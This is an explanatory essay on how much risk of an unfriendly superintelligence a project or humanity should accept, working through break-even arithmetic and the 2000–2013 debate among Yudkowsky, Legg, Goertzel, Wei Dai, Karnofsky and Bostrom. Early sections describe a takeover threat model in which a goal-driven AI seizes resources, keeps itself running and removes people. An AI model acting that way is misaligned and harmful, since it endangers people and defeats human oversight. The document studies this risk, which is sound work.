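# How much risk of an unfriendly AI to accept in order to build a friendly one

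## The choice and its arithmetic

A friendly AI is a very capable artificial intelligence whose actions are good for humanity. An unfriendly AI is just as capable but pursues goals that harm people, usually because its makers made a mistake. Since about 2000, several institutes and companies have set out to build a friendly AI, and each of them risks building an unfriendly one by accident. How much of that risk should a project accept, and how much should everyone else allow? The answer would be none if the world were safe for as long as the project did nothing.

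The phrase "Friendly AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a design he wrote for the non-profit Singularity Institute, he applied it to AI systems that already make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and to anything those systems might later become. Such a system is Friendly if its actions benefit humans and do not harm them. The definition concerns only behaviour, so nothing inside the machine has to resemble human friendship. Yudkowsky gave the murderous machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator 2* as clear examples of "unFriendly" AI. He thought that the stakes of both success and failure grow without limit as the machine becomes more powerful. The question is therefore mostly about superintelligence, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

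*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) gives the standard argument for why people who want a friendly AI might build an unfriendly one. Suppose a machine that is very good at planning has the goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. More computers would help, so the machine has a reason to acquire them, along with the energy and materials they need. It also has a reason to keep itself running and to make itself smarter. Nearly any goal would give it the same reasons. People live on the same energy and materials and would object to losing them, so the machine also has a reason to get people out of the way. Avoiding this requires a goal that includes what humans care about, which is much harder to write down than an instruction to calculate the decimals of pi. We can't count on a smarter machine to see the error, because it can plan just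 as well for a stupid goal as for a wise one.

So a project that gets the hard engineering right but the goal wrong will have built an unfriendly superintelligence. Its attempt to build a friendly one may even have brought that outcome closer. Muehlhauser's *So You Want to Save the World* points out that most research on safe designs would make both kinds of AI easier to build, especially the unfriendly kind, but that without this research people could build only the unfriendly kind. This is an argument that the risk is above zero, but it gives no estimate of how large the risk is. It also dates from a time when people imagined programmers writing a goal into the machine. Companies now train their models on examples and feedback and then look at how they behave. Training can still produce a wrong goal, but the older argument is a poor guide to how often it will.

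Holding back is also dangerous. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that there is no "risk-free baseline" to retreat to, because 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and a friendly superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Other catastrophes could also happen in the meantime. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, named nuclear weapons, climate change and engineered pandemics in an interview with Andy Fitch about Ord's book *The Precipice*. Muehlhauser and Bostrom warn that if a team has built a powerful AI and kept it locked up, other teams are probably not far behind and may be less cautious.

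### The break-even risk

The launch risk, p, is the probability that an AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction if the project launches it now. Let W be the chance of a good outcome if the project holds back, including the chance that it launches later with a safer system. If every future is either good or a catastrophe, launching now gives a good outcome with probability 1 − p. Launching is therefore better whenever

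1 − p > W, which is the same as p < 1 − W.

The break-even risk, 1 − W, is the launch risk at which the two courses give the same chance of a good outcome. "Launch" is a simplification. Bostrom grants that superintelligence may arrive through a long series of upgrades and deployments rather than a single launch, but he thinks the reasoning still applies.

An invented example shows how the sum behaves. Suppose that, if the project waits, a rival launches first with probability 0.6, and that the rival's AI has a 70% chance of causing a catastrophe. Otherwise the project launches later, by which time it has brought its own risk down to 5%. Then

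W = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.56,

and the break-even risk is 44%. A project whose AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone should, on this sum, launch it today. Now keep everything the same except that the rival is slow and gets there first with a probability of only 0.1. W becomes 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.885, the break-even risk drops to 11.5%, and the same project with the same 30% AI should wait. The project's own safety has not changed; only the competition has.

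| Chance that the rival launches first | W | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.885 | 11.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.755 | 24.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 70% |

The break-even risk is an average of the rival's 70% and the project's own later 5%, each weighted by how likely that launch is. Every ten points of extra probability that the rival launches first add 6.5 points to the risk the project may run. A higher estimate of the rival's risk also raises the break-even risk. If the rival's AI were 30% likely to cause a catastrophe instead of 70%, the 44% in the first case would fall to 20%. Both inputs are hard to know, and a project that wants to launch has a motive to overestimate both. It may also have raised one of them, if its entry into the field made the rival hurry.

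The break-even risk also depends on who is choosing. A government that could hold both developers back until the risk was down to 5% would have a W of 0.95 and so a break-even risk of 5%. The project, which has no such power over its rival, has a break-even risk of 44%. Both figures can be right, because whether a launch risk is acceptable depends on what else the chooser could do. A break-even risk of 44% is bleak, since it means that the project's best alternative has only a 56% chance of turning out well.

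This result depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else goes wrong after a successful launch. Muehlhauser reports the same hope, that AI could destroy the human species but, if done right, could save it from every other threat to its existence. Suppose instead that the project's friendly AI gave no protection against the rival, who goes ahead anyway with probability 0.6 and a 70% chance of catastrophe. Then even a flawless launch leaves only a 0.58 chance of a good outcome. Launching beats holding back only if (1 − p) × 0.58 is greater than 0.56, which requires p to be under about 3.4%. In this example, then, nearly all of the case for going first at a high risk depends on the winner being able to stop everyone else.

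### What waiting costs, and to whom

So far the only drawback of waiting we have counted is ground lost to the rival. Counting the others is easier with the distinction between state risk and step risk, which the EA Forum wiki entry *State vs. step risk* traces to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk is danger that builds up with time spent in a vulnerable condition. For example, if nobody can deflect asteroids, a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk, which Ord calls "transition risk", is danger that comes once, with a transition, such as the launch of a superintelligence that may turn out unfriendly. State risk is always a reason to leave the vulnerable condition quickly, while the effect of step risk on timing depends on whether delay makes the step safer.

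In the break-even calculation, p is a step risk, while W includes both the step risk of whoever launches later and the state risk that builds up before they do. In the slow-rival example, suppose ten years pass before anyone launches. If other existential catastrophes have a hazard rate of 1% a year, meaning a 1% chance each year that one happens if none has happened yet, the chance of getting through the ten years is about 0.90. W then falls from 0.885 to 0.80, and the break-even risk rises from 11.5% to 20%. With a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, it rises only to 12.4%. To justify a large gamble by citing nuclear weapons and pandemics, someone therefore needs to think that the annual risk from them is high.

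People would also go on dying of ordinary causes during a ten-year delay. How much that matters depends on whose welfare is counted. The impersonal view counts everyone who might ever live, including people who will exist only if humanity survives. The person-affecting view counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. If a ten-year delay lowered the launch risk by one percentage point, it would be worthwhile on the impersonal view, because it would also protect all later generations, and Ord notes that humanity would have about a million years left if it lasted as long as a typical species. The delay would not be worthwhile on the person-affecting view, because about 620 million people would die during those ten years, at 170,000 deaths a day, whereas one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 80 million expected deaths among people alive today.

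The break-even risk is therefore higher on the person-affecting view. In the case of the slow rival and the ten-year wait, again ignoring other catastrophes, between 7% and 8% of the people now alive would die before anyone launched an AI. If a friendly AI would have saved them, a living person's chance of reaching the good outcome falls from 0.885 to about 0.82, and the break-even risk rises from 11.5% to about 18%. The break-even risk stays near 11.5% on the impersonal view, because those deaths, though still a loss, are small compared with everything that depends on humanity surviving.

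### What the comparison leaves out

In many possible futures, humanity survives but does not do well. Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk, quoted in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), covers the extinction of intelligent life from Earth and also "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord gave Fitch two examples of such destruction, a collapse so complete that people remain foragers forever and a "world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime. The second could result from an AI that does exactly what its owners want, so *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by the AI.

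How a success would be used can change the answer. The project with the 30% launch risk and the fast rival has a 0.70 chance of avoiding catastrophe if it launches and 0.56 if it holds back. If one in five of its successes would leave a small group permanently in charge of everyone else, its chance of a good outcome from launching also falls to 0.56, and the advantage is gone. But the rival's successes, and the project's own later ones, may be no better. If one in five goes the same way in every case, both chances fall by the same proportion and launching is still the better choice. The comparison therefore depends on whether the project is more likely to abuse a victory if it launches now than the rival would be, or than the project itself would be later. Some futures might also be worse than extinction. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) leaves them out to keep the mathematics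 simple, and so does the break-even calculation.

The probability of extinction is harder to establish than that of ordinary risks. Ord told Fitch that to pin down a one-percent chance, a scientist might want a thousand trials with about ten bad results. Extinction can't be tested this way, so its probability has to be judged from the best available evidence, and Ord concedes that this kind of judgement brings its own danger of overreaction.

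Taking an average deals with part of the difficulty. Suppose the project facing the fast rival thinks its launch risk is equally likely to be 10% or 60%. The average is 35%, which is below the 44% risk of holding back, so launching is the better choice, with a 0.65 chance of a good outcome. But suppose a test could show which figure is right before the rival moves. The project would then launch if the risk was 10% and hold back if it was 60%, and its chance of a good outcome would be 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.73. Comparing only launching and holding back leaves out this option. Bostrom makes the same point in general terms, arguing that once tests can reveal something about the danger, it is better to choose a rule for responding to their results than a fixed launch date. The rule is only useful if the people in charge will act on a bad result.

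The break-even sum does not account for whether the people at risk have agreed to it, as a patient does before an operation with a one-in-ten chance of death. Ord observes that most of the people whom today's governments affect cannot vote, some because they are children and many more because they are not yet born. Adults also have little say when a company makes the decision. Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead* that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has more influence than almost anyone over the race to superintelligence, and so over whether Häggström, who is 58, lives to be 65.

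Delay also harms people who did not agree to it. Bostrom argues that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less time to wait for a safer one. A strict requirement of consent would rule out both launch and delay, since nobody could get eight billion people to agree to either. A looser requirement would be that the decision go through a public body accountable to the people at risk. In the invented example, if that body could also bind every developer, its break-even risk would be 5%, compared with 44% for the project on its own.

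## The first plan to build a friendly AI, and its critics, 2000 to 2013

The first people to plan a friendly AI were in a hurry. In *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy document from around 2000, Yudkowsky set out how to reach the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of minds smarter than human ones. He first imagined building up an AI industry. After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, he added a note replacing the industry with a small private team that would write a "seed AI", a program that improves its own design. In those years he barely considered that such a program might turn out badly. He later recalled believing that any superintelligence humanity survived long enough to create would be too smart to go wrong. If that were true, launching one would carry no risk, and any delay would be a loss.

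By June 2001, when he published *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had accepted that programmers would have to design the machine's goals with care. He still wanted to move fast. One reason he gave, in a chapter on policy, was that people reason badly about risks to everyone's survival. If every such risk seems equally unacceptable to them, they may reject a plan that certainly carries a 20% risk and prefer one with a 95% chance of ending in a 90% risk and a supposed 5% chance of no risk. The plan they prefer has an 85.5% chance of catastrophe. In break-even terms, refusing to build leaves a W of only 14.5% on these numbers, so launching is better at any risk below 85.5%.

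Yudkowsky invented those figures to expose a mistake, and he gave no estimate of his own project's risk. The 95% does reflect his belief that an attempt to give up AI would almost certainly fail. He was answering Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had called in 2000 for humanity to relinquish some dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky argued that if the United States and most other countries banned AI, computers would keep getting faster until a country outside the ban could build an AI, then a small faction, and eventually a lone hacker in a basement.

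He also argued that faster computers were a reason not to wait. With more computing power, building an AI takes less insight, but making it friendly takes as much understanding as before. Delay would therefore let less and less capable people build an AI without making safety any easier. He concluded that the best time to build a friendly AI was soon after computers first became powerful enough to run one. He expected friendliness to take at most a tenth of the programmer-hours that the rest of the AI took, so a careful project would be only slightly slower than a careless one.

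He allowed that this would fail in one case. If developers had far more computing power than an AI strictly needs, they could evolve one by trial and error instead of designing it. Making the AI friendly would then be most of the work, and a project that skipped it would win. He thought humanity might survive that with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred. The way companies now train AI looks more like this exception than the case he planned for.

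Yudkowsky also opposed regulation. He expected legislators to choose rules that sounded strict but didn't work, and he preferred to rely on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to get friendliness right. *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) called this neglect of politics a fundamental error. Yudkowsky was assuming that people who are good at building AI will also be good at noticing when they shouldn't build it, though he soon decided that he had been a counterexample.

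### The change of mind

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes looking back in late 2002 at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997. He concluded that, to the extent they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed everyone. Friendliness was a much smaller target than he had supposed, but he was more bothered by how he had reasoned about the danger. He had said he was allowing for a fundamental mistake, and had then constructed careful arguments for going ahead without full knowledge. Failure had never felt real to him, and he compared himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents happen but doesn't wear a seat belt.

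He suspected other researchers of the same thing. AI researchers can easily picture a rival announcing success first, but find it much harder to picture their own mistake killing six billion people. When they argue that delaying for safety would let others win, they are comparing a danger they can vividly imagine with one they can barely imagine. This is a reason to expect people to find the argument more convincing than they should, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

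Yudkowsky then adopted the standard "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He added that nobody was grading him on a curve, meaning that even the best project in the world would kill everyone if it wasn't good enough. He told a reader that his past failures were why he had not yet written any code.

A near-zero limit on launch risk is hard to reconcile with the break-even calculation, because it makes sense only if holding back is nearly sure to end well, and Yudkowsky did not think that. It makes more sense as a rule for people whose estimates are unreliable. Suppose the project with the fast rival and the 44% break-even risk estimates its launch risk at 20%. On those figures it should launch. But if there is an even chance that its analysis is wrong in the way Yudkowsky's was, and the true risk in that case is 99%, the average risk is about 60% and the project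 should wait. Any chance of such a mistake above roughly 30% reverses the decision, but the team has to estimate that chance too.

In his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, also from 2008, he argued that developers could not add friendliness to a finished design at the last moment, and that some methods might produce a powerful AI whose workings its makers did not understand. A careful team would have to avoid those methods, so caution could add much more time than he had expected in 2001. He was also less committed to the project than his landmine imagery suggests. In a passage that Wei Dai quoted in *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011), he wrote that he had no strong confidence that friendly AI was easier or safer than making humans more intelligent, and that he might switch jobs if a better route turned up.

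### Legg's objection

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, commented on the 2008 post. He understood Yudkowsky's plan as finding an extremely robust solution to friendliness first and building a powerful AI only afterwards. Legg thought this was risky because a team with no concrete design would probably miss important things about safety. He also expected that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, in which case another team would build one before the careful team did.

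Yudkowsky replied that working on friendliness meant working on AI with most of the possible designs ruled out as unstable, so it could not be a separate part that came before or after the AI. He said he had already found several basic problems that looked fatal, and that other researchers wanted to press on without understanding even those. He compared the difficulty to a blank wall, which is no lower for someone short of time. He thought nobody could in practice pay attention to both the problem and the competition, though it was possible in theory.

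Legg answered that none of this addressed his point. He argued that the Institute was one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods, so it would probably not succeed first and its work would probably not matter. If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligence anyway, he preferred one that would probably kill us to one that almost certainly would. He summarised his position as "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can handle about as wide a range of problems as a person can.

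An example with invented numbers shows where Legg and Yudkowsky disagreed. Suppose the careful team has a one-in-ten chance of finishing first, with a 5% launch risk by then, and that any rival's AI is 99% likely to kill everyone. If the team holds back, the chance of survival is W = 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.104, so the break-even risk is about 90%. A half-finished design with an 80% launch risk would be dreadful but still worth launching, as Legg concluded. Yudkowsky could accept this arithmetic and still refuse to launch, because he did not believe that a half-understood design had a risk as low as 80%. If the true risk was 99.99%, launching would cut the chance of survival from about one in ten to one in ten thousand.

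Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, argued that a team should launch if it really knew that its design had a 1% chance of working and that doom was otherwise 99.9% certain. The 1% chance is ten times the 0.1% it would get by waiting. But he thought a team would hardly ever know this. Either it wouldn't understand the problem well enough to have any real chance, or it would understand it so well that it could be more than 99% confident. In between, extra effort barely raises the chance of success. He compared this to guessing a 150-bit key when you know the first 100 bits. Learning ten more makes a correct guess about a thousand times more likely, but the chance is still only one in a trillion.

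Yudkowsky called this a good reply and joked that Nesov must be channelling him. So his standard had an exception for desperate circumstances, and by 2022 he was saying he would accept any chance below 50% of killing more than a billion people.

Legg disagreed with Yudkowsky and Nesov about how safety improves with effort. If each year of work takes a few percentage points off the launch risk, Legg is right that a team should do what it can in the time it has. But partial work is useless to the team that launches if the risk stays near 100% until someone understands the whole problem. Nobody in the discussion had evidence about which was the case. Yudkowsky did not set out his list of fatal problems in the thread, and such a list doesn't show that every partial solution fails. Tim Tyler, another reader, doubted that the outcomes were pass or fail and expected a range of better and worse futures.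 He warned that someone who believes they are pass or fail may also gamble everything on passing.

A commenter called Yvain asked what a team should do about its competitors in the meantime. Yvain argued that an AI built by people who had thought about friendliness was more likely to be friendly than one built by people who hadn't, so the careful team should keep researching until the last moment at which it could still win, and then build its AI. Yudkowsky replied, without naming that moment, that there was an upper limit to how clever a person could be while still charging ahead. He hoped that researchers good enough to build a superintelligence would see the danger and slow down, as he had, and he called this the last thread on which everyone's fate hung.

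This argument is weak. A later reader, writing as William_Quixote, pointed out that intelligent people can value different things, and that some are willing to take large risks with other people's lives. Institutions can also push a person to pursue their aims instead of his own. Yudkowsky said himself that he was generalising from one case, and the person in that case had no investors to put that kind of pressure on him.

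I think Carl Shulman, a researcher the Institute later employed for several years, gave the fairest verdict in the thread. He wrote that cutting back on precautions because a rival is more reckless is "not wrong", but that people make mistakes when they apply this reasoning in a biased way.

### Goertzel on proof and disaster

Legg had accepted that a careless AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Ben Goertzel, who led the open-source AGI project OpenCog, did not. The Institute had helped to fund OpenCog in 2008, and he had held the title of its Director of Research. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, was responding to people who had told him that they hoped his project would fail, so that he didn't kill them. He could not find a clear argument for their view in print, so he put one together himself from four premises:

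1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would soon drift into something that had no respect for ours.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, in which it improves itself very rapidly and nobody can stop it.
4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably friendly design will very likely end in an AI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

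Goertzel found the claim about random minds plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring some sense of connection with other beings. He rejected the rest. Human values have changed a great deal over history and seemed to him fairly robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before an AI had plainly shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. Showing that a terrible outcome is possible does not show that it is likely, and he said he had no strong sense of the odds if a takeoff began from an AI that seemed friendly but had not been proven so.

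Goertzel was right that the argument multiplies several uncertain steps. If a hard takeoff has an 80% chance of happening, and then an 80% chance of ending badly, the combined chance is 64%, well short of near certainty. But 64% would still be an appalling risk, so his objection doesn't settle whether to build. His answer on fragile values is also incomplete. The main difficulty may be giving a machine human values in the first place, rather than keeping them from drifting afterwards. Goertzel partly conceded this when he wrote that human values are too fuzzy to formalise and that a machine would learn them best by living among people.

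His doubts about proof are stronger. A mathematical proof applies to a physical computer only under assumptions about physics, and physicists have revised those before. "Friendliness" is too vague to state as a goal in a theorem. He also suspected that any general intelligence running on realistic computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable. If he was right, a rule against building AI without a proof would mean never building it. That would have been awkward for the Institute, since Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that relinquishing AI was impossible. Nesov had already given the best available answer, that "provable" should mean knowing what you are doing with something like 99% confidence, not absolute certainty.

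Goertzel proposed experiments instead of proof. Researchers would build early systems such as artificial toddlers, laboratory assistants and robot butlers, and study their behaviour, including how ethically they acted. They would then use the results to develop a theory. Humanity would decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build a limited "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. This is a version of testing before launching, which the earlier arithmetic favoured. It works only if the early systems are too weak to take off and people actually stop to make the decision. Goertzel's guess about the path has held up well so far, since developers have built and studied many weaker systems, but this doesn't show that lessons from those systems carry over to a superintelligence.

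Goertzel worried more about malicious people using early AGI than about accidents. He also considered the harm of delay, which Bostrom had weighed in papers from 2003. Goertzel argued that people were dying every day and that other dangerous technologies were advancing, and he suspected that humans could not cope with those technologies unaided. One hostile commenter had likened launching an AGI without complete certainty that it was safe to the Holocaust. Goertzel replied that those who held back beneficial AI over speculative worries were "killing my grandma". Neither side had put a number on the risk of launching.

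Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, took up the argument with Goertzel in January 2012. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), they discussed whether intelligence constrains goals. Goertzel said that turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse struck him as a stupid goal, somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser gave the usual reply, that it is stupid only by the standard of human goals. Muehlhauser has the stronger argument here, because Goertzel was reporting an intuition that people would have whether or not it was evidence about machines.

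### Would a friendly AI team help?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, shared the Institute's fears about unfriendly AI but doubted its plan to build a friendly one. In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, he judged that people of present-day intelligence had a low chance of building a friendly AI, even with unlimited money, and a high chance of building an unfriendly one by accident or helping someone else build one. Humans seemed to him at best barely clever enough to build any superintelligence, and he thought it would be a surprising coincidence if building a safe one took no more intelligence. He guessed that teams of middling ability pose the most danger, because hopeless teams are harmless and brilliant ones might succeed. He preferred to delay AI and first increase the number of very intelligent people, for instance through embryo selection.

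Wei Dai agreed with Yudkowsky that building a friendly AI took more ability than building an unfriendly one. Yudkowsky had inferred in 2001 that the most able people should hurry, before others caught up. Wei Dai inferred instead that even the most able people might be capable of building only an unfriendly AI.

Holden Karnofsky came to the subject as a co-founder of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), he asked about the Institute's output. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the Institute, said that its most important contribution by far had been to point out the problem. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Karnofsky supposed that the Institute had built a superintelligence and had a formal argument for its friendliness, which 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked. If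 the Institute then switched the machine on, he put the chance of an outcome as bad as an unfriendly AI at more than 90%. He admitted that he had no tight argument for this estimate but cited Wei Dai's doubts in support.

Karnofsky thought waiting offered much better odds than that, partly because he expected a safer kind of AI. A "tool" AI would work out answers and show them to people but would not act on its own, just as a map program suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Yudkowsky replied that this was less safe than it sounded. A machine that plans in the real world has to rank an enormous number of plans by some standard, and people can't check a plan that is too complicated for them to follow. Muehlhauser accepted much of Karnofsky's criticism of the Institute's past competence as an organisation, and conceded that it had not yet answered some of his other objections clearly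 in writing.

That exchange did not change Karnofsky's estimate of 90%. Yudkowsky's own rule was to launch nothing unless he was sure it was safe, so in Karnofsky's scenario the Institute would have believed that the risk was close to zero. An outsider looking at the same proof would have put it at 90%. Because the proof was the same, the gap came from how far each of them trusted people to get such an argument right on the first attempt.

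### Who judges the team

One answer to this pessimism was that it was too early to tell, and that a team could investigate whether a friendly AI was feasible and give up if it wasn't. Wei Dai (2012), in *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, thought this was sensible but warned that the investigation could be dangerous too. The team might overrate its abilities. After years of developing theory, its members might be unwilling to abandon the work, and might have become attached to their status as the people who build friendly AI. Even if most of them voted to stop, a few might leave and start their own project, taking the dangerous knowledge with them.

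According to *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012), the Institute planned to find people with exceptional mathematical ability and train them in rationality and the risks of AI. It would then pick the most altruistic and trustworthy of those who became deeply committed, and try them out for three months. A reader of Wei Dai's post noticed the difficulty with any such plan, which is that the people who understand the problem best are likely to be the most attached to working on it. Selecting for deep commitment makes that difficulty worse.

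Other readers suggested checks used in other fields. NASA had software testers whose job was to be slightly at odds with the programmers. Cryptographers choose standard algorithms by having dozens of teams submit designs and attack each other's. In publishing, two proofreaders can work on the same text independently, and the publisher can estimate from their overlap how many errors both missed. If one finds 20 errors and the other 15, with 10 in common, the likely total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. They have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The method assumes that the two miss errors independently. If they share a blind spot, their lists will match closely and the estimate will be too low. Reviewers from one small community, trained on the same essays, might share a blind spot.

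Commenters also discussed whether everyone would wait for a solution, even one that worked. One imagined that researchers prove a theory of friendly AI in 2050, and that governments can afford an AI built without it by 2090 but can't afford one built with it until 2120. The commenter asked whether every government would wait those 30 years when the first to move might control the future. Another thought they would, because by then everybody would know that moving early was suicide. But a proof that one design is safe doesn't prove that all the others are deadly, and a government in a hurry could convince itself that its own design was safe.

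In 2013 Wei Dai put the problem to Muehlhauser, whose organisation was by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Wei Dai wrote that all the proposed checks would at least double the resources a careful team needed and slow it further relative to people who didn't care about friendliness. Meanwhile, its research might help others build AI sooner. He thought the harm probably outweighed the good, and he wanted MIRI to work on strategy instead. *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, also from 2013, adds a reason to doubt any team that claims to have finished. A friendly AI would need correct answers to many different philosophical problems at once, and people who believed they had solved even one have a poor record.

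In his reply, Muehlhauser conceded that he had always thought friendly AI extremely hard, and that he saw only a slim chance that a non-profit would build one before the rest of the world built AGI. For the same reason, he doubted that MIRI could do much to speed up AGI. He was also less sure than Yudkowsky that MIRI should ever try to build a friendly AI itself. But he asked whether Wei Dai wouldn't rather have an AI with 120 points of safety effort put into it than one with 40. When asked what MIRI had learned about strategy from its technical work, he answered "Very little so far".

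The argument from 120 points is the same one Legg made in 2008. It assumes that partial safety work makes the first powerful AI somewhat safer, whoever builds it, which Nesov had denied in his comparison with the key. Within five years, the director of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, was defending its research on grounds that Yudkowsky had rejected. The change also made the research easier to defend, because it could matter even if MIRI didn't build the first powerful AI.

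### What they agreed on by 2013

Muehlhauser had opened his dialogue with Goertzel by listing what he thought they agreed on. AGI was likely this century and would transform the world. It might destroy humanity or be the best thing that ever happened to it, and a good result would take careful effort. Humanity was on a dangerous course anyway and was unlikely to stop developing technology voluntarily. Karnofsky and Wei Dai might have worded some of this differently, but neither was saying the danger was imaginary. Even the Institute had come to treat its founding plan as one possibility among several. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series Muehlhauser began in 2012, lists forming a friendly AI team as one option, along with raising awareness and studying how to confine an AI.

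Work on the problem was still at an early stage. In October 2013, Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that his own next job was to write down the open problems in friendly AI as quickly as possible (Open Philanthropy, *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013). According to Muehlhauser, MIRI was years away from recruiting a team, so no one yet had to decide whether to launch an AI.

They disagreed about the odds. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% for a project that had done everything it could, Goertzel declined to guess, and Yudkowsky intended not to launch until he was sure. They had no experiment to settle it, so much depended on whose judgement to trust. In *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* (2012), Wei Dai looked for unflattering reasons why people like him might oppose the Institute's plan, and found enough that he decided he could not trust any of the critics,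 including himself. He didn't think Yudkowsky and his colleagues were much better at reasoning their way to the right answer. He wrote that he did not know what followed from this, and asked his readers.

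## What humanity as a whole should accept, from 2003 to 2021

Yudkowsky and his critics were mostly arguing about what one small team should do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, asked how fast humanity as a whole should move towards superintelligence. The answer depends on how much is lost with each year of delay, and in 2003 he published two papers that seem to conflict on this.

### The cost of delay

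Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that each year of delay in settling space loses lives that could have been worth living, because an advanced civilisation could support people with the stellar energy that now goes unused. He estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, which has about 10¹³ stars. A computer built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so one star could run 10²⁵ simulated minds and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, the loss is about 10²⁹ lives for every second of delay. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, he also made the estimate with only biological humans. With ten billion of them around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

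Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could have a billion years among the stars, arriving ten million years late would lose 1% of that future, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of risk that it never arrives. He therefore argued that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years. Any delay that people could cause now would last years or decades. On this argument, a utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible total welfare, should care a great deal about whether humanity settles space and hardly at all about when. According to the EA Forum's wiki entry on *Astronomical waste*, people now usually use the phrase to mean the loss from never expanding, although Bostrom coined it for the loss from expanding late.

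The person-affecting view gives a less clear answer, because on that view people who never come to exist lose nothing. If nobody alive in 2003 will live to see space settled, extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive then. Bostrom put this in the same broad class as world poverty and disease, a very important problem but not one that outweighs all the others. But medicine might learn to stop ageing within their lifetimes, and he thought it unwise to put the chance of this below 1%. Some of them could then enjoy billions of years of life, and even a small chance of that might be worth an enormous amount to them. They would need humanity to survive and to be alive themselves when the benefits arrived. On this view, speed must therefore be weighed against safety, while on the impersonal view safety wins whenever the two conflict.

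The ten-million-year figure depends on the future being both long and undiscounted. Bostrom thought his conclusion could hold under some discounting of later welfare, but a steady discount of 1% a year would shrink the ten million years to one. A permanent danger has a similar effect. If existential catastrophes keep a hazard rate of 0.1% a year even after humanity has spread through space, the future lasts a thousand years on average, and a percentage point of risk is worth only about ten years of delay. Riley Harris's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad reports that if existential risks are severe, reducing them is important but not overwhelmingly so, and that the case for reducing them is stronger when they are low. The stakes are again astronomical if the danger is temporary and humanity survives it.

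### A reason to hurry

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to take the risk at some point. Once built, it could help to remove other dangers, such as advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, which he feared people would use in war or terrorism. If superintelligence comes first, humanity may avoid the danger from nanotechnology, but if nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both. He concluded that the way to minimise the total risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

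This argument assumes that superintelligence would be equally risky whether it came before or after nanotechnology. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology 20%. Building superintelligence first gives a 0.70 chance of survival, while building nanotechnology first gives 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. On this assumption, superintelligence should come first even if it is by far the more dangerous of the two. But if the extra years reduced its risk to 10%, building nanotechnology first would give 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, slightly better than building superintelligence first. The paper does not say how much delay is acceptable to allow for more care.

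It also matters that success removes the danger for good. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence whose top goal is friendly would not choose to change that goal, because a friend doesn't want to become someone who would hurt you. He had in mind a machine with an explicit, clearly identified goal, which is the kind he recommended building. Today's trained models have no such goal to inspect, so his argument is less reassuring about them.

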